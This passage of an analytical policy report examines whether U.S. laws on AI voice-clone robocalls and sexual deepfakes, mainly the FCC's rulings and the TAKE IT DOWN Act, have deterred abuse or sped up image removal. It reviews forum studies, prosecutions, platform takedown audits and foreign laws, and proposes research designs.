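The FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), published that September. Two of the draft rules would require callers to get people's specific consent to AI calls and to disclose the AI at the start, according to Klein Moynihan Turco. Honest companies would comply, but a scammer impersonating someone's grandson would not disclose that his voice is artificial. The commission was still working on AI rules when Trump won the 2024 election, and it has since leaned towards looser regulation, according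 to Insurance Journal.

The FCC's proposals of March 2026 deal with telephone numbers and foreign call centres, according to a notice on the page for M&S Law Group's *FCC Makes It Official*. They are not specific to AI, which could be an advantage, because scammers need phone numbers and a route into the American network whether they use a clone, a recording or their own voice. If the commission adopts rules that make either harder to get, cloned-voice scams could fall without anyone having to prove which voices were fake.

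### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be recordings of the calls. Researchers could use detection software to estimate the share of AI voices in calls to the same set of phone lines before and after February 2024. The software can work on real calls. For example, the security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' product as the source of the fake Biden recording. Researchers would have to keep testing the software against known fakes, because a detector that misses newer voices would show a false decline. Companies that store voicemail may still have recordings from before the ruling.

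Even a good count of AI-voice scam calls would not show whether the ruling worked without an estimate of how many there would have been otherwise. The ruling applied in every state, so there are no unaffected states to compare, but it should have influenced American companies much more than fraud rings overseas, which mostly cannot be sued. If it worked, the share of AI voices in sales calls made without consent should have grown more slowly among American companies than among callers abroad. If the share grew at the same rate in both groups, the ruling probably did little.

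Distress scams are too rare and too personal to appear often on test lines, so researchers would have to survey people about them. The survey should ask whether a caller pretended to be a relative and how much money the person lost, without relying on victims to know whether the voice was AI. It would also have to be very large. Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 loses money this way in a year, and the rate then falls by a fifth. Surveys of 180,000 people each year would find about 180 victims in the first year and 144 in the second. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 18, so a drop of 36 would only just stand out. Surveys of 10,000 people would find about ten victims and then eight, a difference too small to tell from chance.

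The FBI could help answer this question at little expense by recording how each scam reached the victim and whether the caller imitated someone the victim knew. Its next annual figures will add a second year of data on AI-related complaints. Both years fall after the ruling, so they can't provide a before-and-after comparison, but they could serve as a baseline for judging the FCC's next rules.

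## Did criminal laws deter people from making and sharing sexual deepfakes?

People often share sexual deepfakes on forums, where researchers can go back and count dated posts. Nobody counted AI-voice scam calls before the FCC's ruling. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted deepfake posts on three sites around the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and found no overall fall. On each site, at least one measure of deepfake activity rose well above the level predicted from activity on the rest of the site.

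The result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it appears, because better AI tools may account for most of the rise and the data end in September 2025, six months before the first conviction under the new law. Passing the Act did not visibly reduce posting on these sites, but nobody yet knows how regular arrests would affect it.

### What Congress made a crime

The Act's criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, a year before platforms had to start removing images (NCOSE, *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*). For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person shown is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is sexually explicit and not a matter of public concern, and that the poster intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, according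 to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

The Act makes it a crime to publish a fake or threaten to publish one. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop does not break it. The Act could therefore reduce the making of deepfakes only indirectly, by discouraging people from publishing them.

### Three forums over 48 weeks

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro date the change to 28 April 2025, when the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 (NAAG, *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, 2025). Trump had already said he would sign it, so from that day anyone following the news could expect the bill to become federal criminal law. MrDeepfakes closed a week later, and the researchers treated the two events as a single shock.

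The cause of the closure is still unknown. NPR suggested a link with the bill. Around the same time, CBC News and the investigative group Bellingcat published reports tying a Canadian pharmacist to the site, so fear of exposure is another possible reason.

The researchers followed 4chan and two sites they call A and B. They withheld the names of those two because publicity could send them more visitors. Site A has a section for deepfakes, with rules that limit it to adults with some public profile. Site B lets users tag their own posts. On 4chan, the researchers chose a board where people ask strangers to make or find sexual images, often of a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

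They counted posts each week from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, covering 25 weeks before the House vote and 23 after it. On sites A and B they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. They could not do this on 4chan because nearly everyone there is anonymous.

### How the synthetic control works

Here the synthetic control predicts the deepfake section's activity from other sections of the same site, so that the researchers do not mistake a site-wide change, such as a summer lull, for an effect of the law:

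1. The researchers collect weekly counts for sections devoted to ordinary pornography. A law on deepfakes should barely affect these, while a site-wide change should affect them all.
2. A program gives each ordinary section a weight. No weight can be negative and they must add up to 1. The program chooses the weights so that the mixture follows the deepfake section as closely as possible in the weeks *before* the vote.
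3. The researchers keep the weights fixed and calculate the same mixture for the weeks after the vote. This is the counterfactual.
4. They subtract the mixture from the real count each week. The average difference is the estimated effect.

Suppose a deepfake section has 100 posts a week before a law, while one ordinary section has 80 and another has 120. An equal mixture of the two matches it:

(0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 120) = 100.

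After the law, the ordinary sections have 90 and 130 posts a week, so the mixture predicts 110. If the deepfake section has 150, the gap is 40.

A gap of 40 posts means little if the mixture was often off by that much before the law. The researchers square each week's error, average the squares separately for the weeks before and after the vote, and divide the later average by the earlier one. If the mixture was typically off by 5 posts before the law and by 40 afterwards, the ratio is 1,600 / 25 = 64.

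They then run a placebo test. They pretend that each ordinary section was the one the law affected, build a mixture for it from the others, and calculate its ratio in the same way. On site A, 27 sections remained, counting the deepfake section, after the researchers dropped those that were nearly empty or that no mixture could match. The deepfake section had the largest ratio of all. If nothing special had happened to it, and it were otherwise like the rest, it would have had the same chance of coming first as any other section:

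p = 1/27 ≈ 0.037.

### What happened on each site

The table gives the results for posts. The figures for a typical week are rough and come from dividing each section's yearly total by the number of weeks.

| Site and section | Posts in a typical week | Average gap after the vote | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 10,000 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
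| Site B, "AI-generated" | 900 | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 200 | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 500 | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Site A's deepfake section also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than its control, and site B's "AI-generated" category gained 11 more. Both increases ranked first in their placebo tests.

The increase on site A is large, about half of a typical week's posts. The gap on 4chan is bigger in absolute terms, but the evidence is weaker. Only ten boards there passed the quality checks, so the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.100, however large the jump. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but it would not be significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

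The 4chan figure also overstates the number of new requests, because it counts every reply. The board had 496,531 posts in 42,234 threads over the study, or about 12 posts per thread. At that length, 3,294 extra posts a week would be about 280 extra threads. About 86 percent of opening posts in the researchers' sample asked for sexual deepfakes, so the increase would be around 240 requests a week. Some of the rise could also have come from longer threads rather than new ones.

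The 4chan outage in April makes the estimate even less certain. Both the request board and its mixture were still recovering when the House voted, and they did not return to their earlier trend until around 19 May. The request board was below the mixture before the outage and rose above it soon after the vote. The vote may have caused this, or people who wanted deepfakes may have come back faster than everyone else.

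On site B, "Fakes" ranked 23rd of 43, so more than half of the sections differed from their mixtures at least as much as it did. "Celebrities" fell, but seven other sections had larger ratios. Neither result counts as a change. The researchers also had to discard the contributor counts for both tags because no mixture matched them before the vote.

### Better tools as a rival explanation

The placebo test can show that the deepfake section followed an unusual pattern, but not why. The p-value of 0.037 assumes that the section was like the others apart from the law. But the sections probably differed in 2025 for another reason. AI image and video generators were improving quickly, which helped people make deepfakes but not post ordinary photographs.

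This could hide a real deterrent effect. If better tools alone would have added 1,000 posts a week to site A's deepfake section, and fear of prosecution prevented 260 of them, the study would have found a gap of about 740, almost exactly what it did find. The data are equally consistent with the law having had no effect.

A better control would be AI-made pornography of people who do not exist, since it is made with the same tools but the Act does not cover it. Site B's "AI-generated" tag is close to such a control, because it covers anything made with AI, which probably includes many invented women. Its "Fakes" tag is for images altered to look like someone else. After the vote, "AI-generated" grew, "Fakes" continued on its earlier trend and "Celebrities" fell slightly, as we would expect if the law had discouraged some people from faking real women.

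The same pattern would appear if users had simply switched tags. Site B had also only recently introduced the "AI-generated" tag, so part of the tag's growth may come from users discovering it. Most of the evidence for a rise on site B comes from this tag, which is further from the legal definition of a deepfake than "Fakes" is.

### The early rise on site A

Site A's deepfake section lagged behind its mixture in November and December 2024, started to move ahead of it in mid-March 2025 and was clearly ahead by mid-April.

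Because this rise began before the House vote, the researchers reran the analysis as if the shock had come on 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts was almost the same, at 763 a week. The ratio of errors jumped from 79 to 635, mainly because the "before" period no longer included weeks when the section was already diverging from its comparison. The rise therefore holds with either date, but the check weakens the claim that the vote or the closure of MrDeepfakes caused it.

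It is also unclear why people would respond to a coming ban by posting more. Some may have moved from sites they thought would close. Another possible cause of the increase is Wan 2.1, the first of Alibaba's popular open video generators, released in late February 2025. Its release fits the timing at site A about as well as any event in Congress or London does, but nobody has tested this explanation.

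### How much of the rise came from MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity between platforms. Their own numbers make that hard to accept as the main explanation. They cite a count of 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over its whole life of about seven years, or an average of roughly 130 posts a week. If every one of those posts had moved to site A, they would have made up 18 percent of the increase there:

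130 / 737 ≈ 0.18.

MrDeepfakes was probably busier by 2025 than its lifetime average, and some of its many visitors who never posted may have begun posting elsewhere. Displacement could therefore account for more than 18 percent. But site A's rise began while MrDeepfakes was still open, and the researchers describe clear net growth on top of any movement between sites, so market growth explains the numbers better than displacement does.

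MrDeepfakes was famous and had a large audience, but its closure removed only a small part of the supply of sexual deepfakes. It had fewer contributors than Site A, whose deepfake section alone had almost 11,000 in the study year.

### What the people who stayed said

Medeiros and colleagues studied forum discussions between June and November 2025, a period covering the first months in which publishing a sexual deepfake was a federal crime. They found that many members knew about the laws but were not worried about them, which fits the post counts. But this evidence on deterrence is biased, because anyone who read about the Act and gave up would have left the forum, and only the people it had failed to deter would remain.

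People making and sharing sexual deepfakes had some reason not to worry in 2025. The Act was new, no court had convicted anyone under it, and the sites did not yet have to remove anything. Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, and that chance was close to zero.

### Convictions and charges under the Act

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude photographs. He sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father, and threatened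 to circulate other fakes unless the women's mothers sent him nude pictures of themselves.

A judge sentenced a man to 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had more than 3,000 real and AI-made abuse images. The digital-forgery charge under the Act could have contributed at most three years, and the rest came from laws that already existed, although the headline credits the Act with the sentence.

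The case offers little evidence of deterrence. Local police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, but he continued after his release, and by April he was messaging one victim's co-workers despite a protection order. He stopped only after the FBI arrested him in June. The Act could apply only to what he published after 19 May, in the last few weeks of a campaign that had run since December. It may still have helped prosecutors, because Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes.

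The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (May 2026) describes two more cases, against a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors allege that since the day the Act took effect, the older man published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views, and the younger man published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Both men are presumed innocent. If the allegations are true, the older man published about seven albums a week throughout the first year in which doing so was a crime.

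By July 2026, Beck had counted only these three defendants. All three were relatively easy to find. Strahler knew his victims and had dated several of them, and the FBI linked the New Jersey man to his account by matching his profile picture with driver's licence records. A careful stranger on 4chan leaves investigators much less evidence. Beck also doubts that the Act will do much about the isolated ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images and never attracts the FBI's attention.

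Three people in fourteen months is very few compared with the nearly 11,000 contributors to one section of site A. Many of those contributors probably live outside the United States, and some may have posted nothing illegal, but anyone who looked up the odds would have had little reason to worry.

### Cases under older and state laws

Counting only charges under the Act understates enforcement, because prosecutors often choose to charge people under other laws. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged the man with cyberstalking in June 2026. That charge carries up to five years in prison, compared with two under the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports a 60-month sentence in Utah for a man whose phone held digitally altered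 sexual images of children. Laws against child sexual abuse images had covered such pictures of real children for decades.

States also bring cases. In November 2026, a man in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, faced 12 felony counts under a new state law on AI-made intimate images (Hanson, 2026, *Kenosha County man faces 12 felony counts under new Wisconsin AI law*). Nobody appears to publish a national total of such prosecutions. A total would be useful because local police are more likely than the FBI to handle a case against a schoolboy or an ex-boyfriend, and most states now have a law the police could use.

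### Seizing the websites

The Justice Department can also use the Act against the sites. In June 2026 it seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, including heads of state and journalists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls it the first seizure of a domain under the Act. To get the warrant, prosecutors had to show a judge probable cause that the sites were breaking the Act, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

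The investigation began with a tip from Italian police. American investigators shared their evidence with France through the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The Americans could act against a site run from abroad because an American company keeps the register of all .com addresses. They could not do the same to a site whose address ends in another country's code, so a future operator may choose such an address.

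Seizing a domain does not delete the site's files, and an operator who is still free can register another domain the same day, so the arrest in France may matter more than the seizure. American and French authorities repeated the approach in October, when they seized two domains and arrested a man suspected of running a site that sold hacked intimate images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). Those images were real photographs and videos, some of children.

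No published study has tracked where CFAKE's users went. Researchers could repeat the three-forum analysis around June 2026, with AI images of invented people as an extra control. They would again have trouble separating the effects of events that happened close together, because platforms' removal duty began on 19 May and prosecutors announced the New York charges a day later.

### South Korea and Britain

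South Korea's law goes much further than the American one. In September 2024 its National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes to seven years. Punishing viewers could in theory shrink the audience as well as the supply.

South Korean police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and 180 in 2023. They recorded about 300 in the first seven months of 2024, or around 40 a month. In late August the press exposed networks of Telegram chat groups that sorted victims by school and university. By late September the year's total had passed 800, so police had recorded about 500 more cases in roughly eight weeks. The full-year total was about 1,200, which implies some 130 cases a month after the new law.

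Reports peaked before the law took effect, then fell by about half, to a monthly rate still three times that of the spring. These changes don't reliably track the number of deepfakes, because the peak came from victims checking whether they were in the groups and going to the police. Teenagers made up about four fifths of the suspects in 2024, and some were under 14, too young for South Korean courts to convict.

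England and Wales made it an offence to share sexual deepfakes from 31 January 2024. In 2025 Parliament also made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, and the government brought that change into force in February 2026, after the uproar over Grok. The sharing offence covers both real and fake images, so recorded offences can't show whether deepfake sharing has changed unless police record deepfakes separately. The ban on creation has been in force for only ten months, but the American Act has no such ban, so comparing the two countries might eventually show whether banning creation adds any deterrence.

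### What surveys can say so far

A survey can reach victims who never went to the police and makers who were never caught. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2 percent said they had been victims, and 1.8 percent admitted to making, sharing or viewing them in ways the survey counted as perpetration. People reported both victimization and perpetration even in countries with specific laws, and the researchers took this as a sign that the laws were not enough to deter people.

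The evidence does not support that strong a conclusion, because a single survey cannot show whether more people would have made or shared sexual deepfakes without the laws. People still steal in every country that bans theft, but that does not mean theft laws deter no one.

The figures cited for schools are mostly tallies of incidents. Medeiros and colleagues cite one that found cases at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims. It includes only cases that came to light, so it is a minimum and will keep rising as reporters look harder. UNICEF's survey implies 1.2 million child victims, which suggests that such tallies may be far too low. Measuring deterrence would require asking comparable pupils the same questions several years in a row.

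### Comparing states that legislated at different times

No study appears to have compared American states before and after they passed sexual-deepfake laws. That comparison would be the most informative test available, because new tools reach every state at about the same time, while states passed their laws at different times. Fourteen states passed their first such law in 2025 alone.

Researchers would use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 2 percent of pupils in one group of states were victims in 2023, and 3 percent in 2025, after those states had passed laws. In states that had not yet legislated, the share rose from 2 percent to 3.5 percent. Abuse grew in both groups, but it grew by half a percentage point less where there was a law:

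(3.0 − 2.0) − (3.5 − 2.0) = −0.5.

The laws' estimated effect is half a point. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the laws, which researchers could check by comparing the groups over several earlier years.

The method suits school cases best. A boy who makes a fake of a classmate usually lives in the same state, so it is clear which law applies. The method would not work for 4chan, whose users may live anywhere.

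The study would have to be large. If 3 percent of pupils are victims each year and a law cuts that by a fifth, the rate falls by 0.6 percentage points. For that drop to be twice the typical chance error, researchers would need about 12,000 pupils in each of the four groups (states with and without a law, before and after), or nearly 50,000 in all. They would need more if victims cluster in particular schools, which is likely.

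A survey begun now would have almost no comparison group, because almost every state has its own law and the federal law applies in all of them. Researchers could still ask people aged 18 to 22 whether anyone made a fake nude of them when they were at school, and in which year and state. Some people would misremember and some victims would never have known, but these errors should be similar in states that passed laws early and those that passed them late. The study could then estimate how state laws affected the young offenders whom local police are most likely to catch, before Congress acted.

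## Are reported images removed faster under takedown laws?

Removal has probably become faster on some large platforms, but this is unconfirmed. By early December, more than six months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty began, nobody seemed to have published removal times under it, including the FTC and the large platforms. The best evidence that a legal duty speeds up removal is a 2024 experiment, done before this duty existed, in which X removed every fake nude that researchers reported under copyright law and none that they reported under X's own rules.

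### How the 48 hours work

The removal duty covers sites that mainly host what users post and, according to an FTC template for warning letters (2026), any public site that publishes NCII in the regular course of business. This includes a "revenge porn" site whose owner picks all the pictures. It is unclear whether the duty covers companies that only make image generators, because they may not host anything that users post.

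The 48-hour deadline starts only when the platform has a complete request, with enough information to find the image. The platform has the same deadline to search for identical copies, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*. If the platform does nothing, the victim can complain to the FTC through a website the agency opened for these complaints. If the FTC counted each image left online as one violation and sought the maximum penalty of $53,088 for each, a platform that left 200 images online could owe about $10.6 million.

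A victim can wait much longer than the time counted against the platform, which starts with the first complete request. Suppose a woman reports a fake at noon on Monday but leaves out its web address. The platform asks for the address at noon on Wednesday, she replies at noon on Thursday, and the platform removes the picture at noon on Friday. The removal counts as taking 24 hours, well within the deadline, but she waited four days.

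### X before the duty existed

Before May 2026, victims who reported deepfakes mostly had to rely on platforms to remove them voluntarily. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge in which more than half of the people who had reported non-consensual intimate images got no response. About 41 percent had reported content more than three times to try to get one.

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of report affected removal. They used an image generator to make nude pictures of five fictional women and searched for each face online to check that it matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts.

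The researchers then posed as the women in the pictures. They reported the posts from five accounts on X's copyright form and the posts from the other five on its form for non-consensual nudity. They kept the messages as similar as the forms allowed. The copyright message began "I own the copyright to this photo" and the nudity message began "This is a photo of me". In both, the sender said she did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately.

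| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Action against the accounts | X temporarily suspended all five | None |

X's rules already banned the images reported through both forms, and its policy was to suspend the original poster immediately and permanently. But a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from a lawsuit, and in 2024 X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a report of a fake nude. "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies," Li, the lead researcher, told Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

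Two other explanations deserve some weight. X received more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so it had a well-practised system for handling them. This is only weak evidence against Li's reading, since X presumably built the system because the law required it. X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have. X may have set the reports aside for that reason, but it never wrote back to say so, whereas it asked for more information when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too short in a trial run.

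The 25 copyright removals were also probably closer to five decisions, because X took down all the pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other. If each form produced only five decisions and the forms worked equally well, the chance that all five successes would fall on the copyright side is 1 in 252, so luck is still an unlikely explanation for the difference.

It is unclear how far the result applies beyond X. Elon Musk had loosened X's moderation after buying it in 2022, and other platforms may have acted on nudity reports without any legal pressure. The women in the images were also invented, and each post drew about eight views in three weeks, so nobody was sharing, saving or independently reporting the pictures. A real victim may have friends who also report the image, but she may also face someone who keeps reposting it.

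The audit also used copyright claims, which most deepfake victims can't make. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, and deepfake victims didn't make the fakes. X's fast copyright form was therefore mostly useful to people whose own photographs had leaked.

Li and colleagues note that attention to new content online tends to peak within about 30 hours. If a victim finds a fake after a day and its removal takes another two days, it comes down after attention has usually peaked. Removal would still protect her if an employer searched for her name a month later.

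### The same copyright law on smaller sites

*A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, found far slower removal outside X. It examined 1,564 copyright requests about intimate images from the Lumen archive, repeatedly checking whether the 70,502 web addresses listed in them still worked. Only 4 percent had gone offline within 48 hours, and more than half were still online after 60 days.

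Most of these requests came from performers trying to stop people copying their paid videos. Requests about private images most often named smaller websites. Lumen also holds many requests that people sent to Google rather than to the site, so some site owners may never have received one. Even so, the gap between 4 percent in two days and X's 100 percent is probably too large for that to explain.

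If the TAKE IT DOWN Act works the way copyright law has, removals should speed up on platforms that the FTC can easily fine and change little elsewhere. X has American offices and advertisers, and money that a court can seize. A small site abroad may have none of these, which would make it as hard for the FTC to fine as for a copyright owner to sue.

### Report forms since May 2026

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option for reports under the Act, and Meta said it had already been complying for several months.

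On five of the 16 platforms, Indicator found no reporting form that people without an account could use, although two of the companies promised one from 19 May. Victims without a Bluesky account apparently had to create one to report a fake of themselves there. Indicator also cites a review by Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels, who found that adverts for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

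Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven platforms between February and May 2026. None gave a clear timetable or a way to ask questions afterwards. X promised to notify people after "a few days". During the review, TikTok and X hid a reported post from the person who reported it but left it visible to everyone else, so a victim who checked from her own account could think it had been removed.

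These reviews took place before the duty began or in its first hours, and they tested the forms, not what happened after someone submitted one. X had a working form in 2024 but removed nothing that the Michigan team reported through it.

Only two of the seven platforms published separate counts of reports of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). X received 76,392 in the second half of 2024. Reddit received 137,536 in the first half of 2025, or about 760 a day, and took action on 49.7 percent. The rest could include mistaken reports, repeats and reports from real victims that Reddit rejected, but the total doesn't separate them. Both counts are from before the takedown duty took effect, and neither includes removal times.

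### Letters from the FTC

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty (FTC, 2026). The agency also told businesses to be ready to prove that they comply, for instance by numbering each request and sending the victim updates (FTC, 2026). If companies do that, they will have a record of how long each removal took.

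On 20 May, a day after the duty began, the FTC sent its letters to 12 nudifier sites, which it did not name, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform with no process for removal requests. They gave each site 48 hours to respond with a plan, but added that the FTC had not formally decided that anyone had broken the law.

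Removal forms are poorly suited to nudifier sites, where a customer uploads a photograph, downloads the fake and posts it elsewhere. Even if the woman pictured finds out which site made the fake, deleting that site's copy doesn't remove the posted one. The FTC's letters may still have been useful as a threat, but the agency doesn't appear to have announced what the 12 sites did next.

The FTC also does not appear to have published how many complaints about platforms it has received. It was still asking for complaints in September, when its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained where to complain if an image was still up after 48 hours. In October it posted details of *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December event for librarians, which suggests that the agency thinks many victims don't yet know about the process.

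Six months without an FTC case over the removal duty could mean that the large platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way, or that the agency has other priorities. Before the deadline, CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reported that experts questioned the agency's resources and priorities. The Michigan result suggests that a legal duty works when companies expect consequences. If they decide that the FTC won't act, reports under the Act could get as little attention as X gave to nudity reports in 2024.

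### Image fingerprints and new fakes

Platforms find copies of an image with a fingerprint, or hash, a short code that software calculates from the picture. A simple kind works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, 9 across and 8 down.
2. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is darker and 0 if it isn't. With eight comparisons in each of eight rows, the fingerprint has 64 digits.
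3. The platform calculates a fingerprint for each new upload and counts how many digits differ from the stored one.

Saving a picture again at lower quality might change two or three of the 64 digits in its hash. An unrelated picture's hash will differ in about 32 digits, the number expected by chance. The platform might treat fewer than ten differences as a match.

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII.org, which lets adults make such a fingerprint on their own phone or computer. The picture stays on the device, and StopNCII sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block matching uploads. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, runs a similar service for images taken before the person turned 18. That service, NCMEC's *Take It Down*, is separate from the Act despite the similar name.

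Fingerprints could solve one problem the Michigan team found. In trial runs, a copyright report against one copy of a picture left the other copies up, even on the same account. The Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies, and the FTC suggests sharing fingerprints through StopNCII. Meta has said it will submit fingerprints of the NCII it removes, so one report on Instagram could block the same picture on other platforms that have joined.

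Fingerprint matching can miss a newly generated fake. If someone puts the same photograph through a nudifier twice, the software generates a different body and perhaps a different background each time, so the two images may have very different fingerprints even though they show the same woman. A heavy crop or an edit can also prevent a match, and video fingerprints are even more sensitive to changes. Harlan and colleagues warn that an abuser who notices the removals can quickly generate and post new versions.

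The Act's wording has the same gap, because a platform must look only for *known identical* copies. Imagine an abuser who posts one new fake every evening and a victim who finds and reports each one at once. If the platform always takes exactly 48 hours, then

1 fake a day × 2 days = 2 fakes online at any moment,

and she files about 30 reports a month. The platform has met every deadline. Software that recognised her face could catch the new versions, but the platform would then have to scan the faces in everyone else's pictures too. For a victim like this, suspending the abuser's account and stopping them from opening another would help more than a shorter deadline.

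### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Other systems make more information public, though none measures quite what the American question needs.

| System | Deadline | Who pursues the platform | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours after a valid request | The victim, then the FTC | No figures required |
| Australia | Normally 24 hours after a formal notice | The eSafety Commissioner | Yearly counts of complaints and notices |
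| Britain | Quickly, with a 48-hour limit planned | The victim or a helpline, with Ofcom overseeing platforms | The helpline's case numbers and removal rate |
| European Union | "Timely" | The victim or an approved organisation | Typical handling times and a database of moderation decisions |

In Australia, a victim can go straight to the eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, whose staff contact the site. In Britain, the Revenge Porn Helpline, another SWGfL service, does similar work but cannot fine anyone. Both have at times reported getting about nine in ten images removed.

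The helpline's staff get images removed by asking, which casts some doubt on the argument that platforms act only under legal pressure. But the staff know whom to ask, and platforms have reason to trust that their requests are genuine. An unknown woman filling in X's form had neither advantage. The helpline's success rates also count images removed at any time, whether after an hour or three months, so they cannot be compared with the American 48-hour deadline. But they suggest that paying trained people to send the reports might achieve as much as a stricter deadline, and would spare victims from looking for the images again.

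Ofcom, the British communications regulator, mainly enforces the Online Safety Act by judging whether a platform's systems are good enough, and does not usually rule on single images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro contrast this with the American law, which puts the crime and the removal duty in one statute. In February 2026 the British government announced its own 48-hour removal limit, and in May Ofcom recommended that platforms use fingerprint matching to find intimate images. If Britain's deadline starts later than America's, researchers will be able to compare the same platforms in the two countries during the gap.

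The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making platforms publish how quickly they remove reported images. It sets no fixed deadline for ordinary reports, but all except the smallest platforms must publish the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content. Large platforms also send their moderation decisions to a public database, where researchers can pick out cases of NCII. The database records when a platform restricted a post but not when the victim complained, and it leaves out complaints that the platform rejected. Researchers therefore can't use it to measure how long victims waited or what share of them got no help.

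### An audit that would settle the question

Researchers could start by repeating the Michigan audit on X using the Act's new form. X removed none of the 25 posts in 2024, so even ten removals would be a clear improvement. That would not prove the Act was the cause, because X was also under pressure over Grok from January 2026. The researchers could randomly send half of the reports through the Act's form and half through the ordinary nudity category. If only the posts reported through the Act's form came down quickly, the law would be the likely reason. If both groups did, X might have improved for some other reason, or might be treating every report as a legal one.

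A useful audit would also cover small sites and need more than 25 reports to each platform. Suppose a platform fails one report in nine. The chance that it would still pass a 25-report test perfectly is

(8/9)²⁵ ≈ 0.05,

so a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate that high. With 100 reports, a perfect score would rule out anything above about 3 percent with the same confidence. The researchers would have to spread the reports over several weeks, since X handled them in batches, and check for removal from an account that had not made the report. They should start the clock at the first report, complete or not.

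Researchers should post each test image along with an identical copy on another account, a cropped copy, and a new fake of the same invented woman. Whether the platform removes these too would show how much the duty to remove copies achieves. Reporting a few pictures that plainly contain no nudity would show whether the platform checks images before deleting them.

An experiment with images of invented women faces a legal difficulty because a request under the Act includes a signed good-faith statement that the person in the image did not consent, and nobody can truthfully sign that for a woman who does not exist. The FTC could run the test itself or agree not to object to one. Helplines could also gather evidence from real cases by using software, with the victim's permission, to check the reported page every hour and record when the image disappeared. Those cases would not be a random sample,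 since people who call a helpline have often already failed to get an image removed, but they would include the repeated uploads that the experiment leaves out.

The quickest way to find out may be to check the companies' own records. WilmerHale advises platforms to log each report, the time of removal and the search for copies in case the FTC asks for them. The FTC could request these records from the 15 companies it wrote to in May and publish the results for each one. It would need to publish more than the median removal time, because a platform that removes 90 images in six hours each and leaves 10 up for a month still has a median of six hours.

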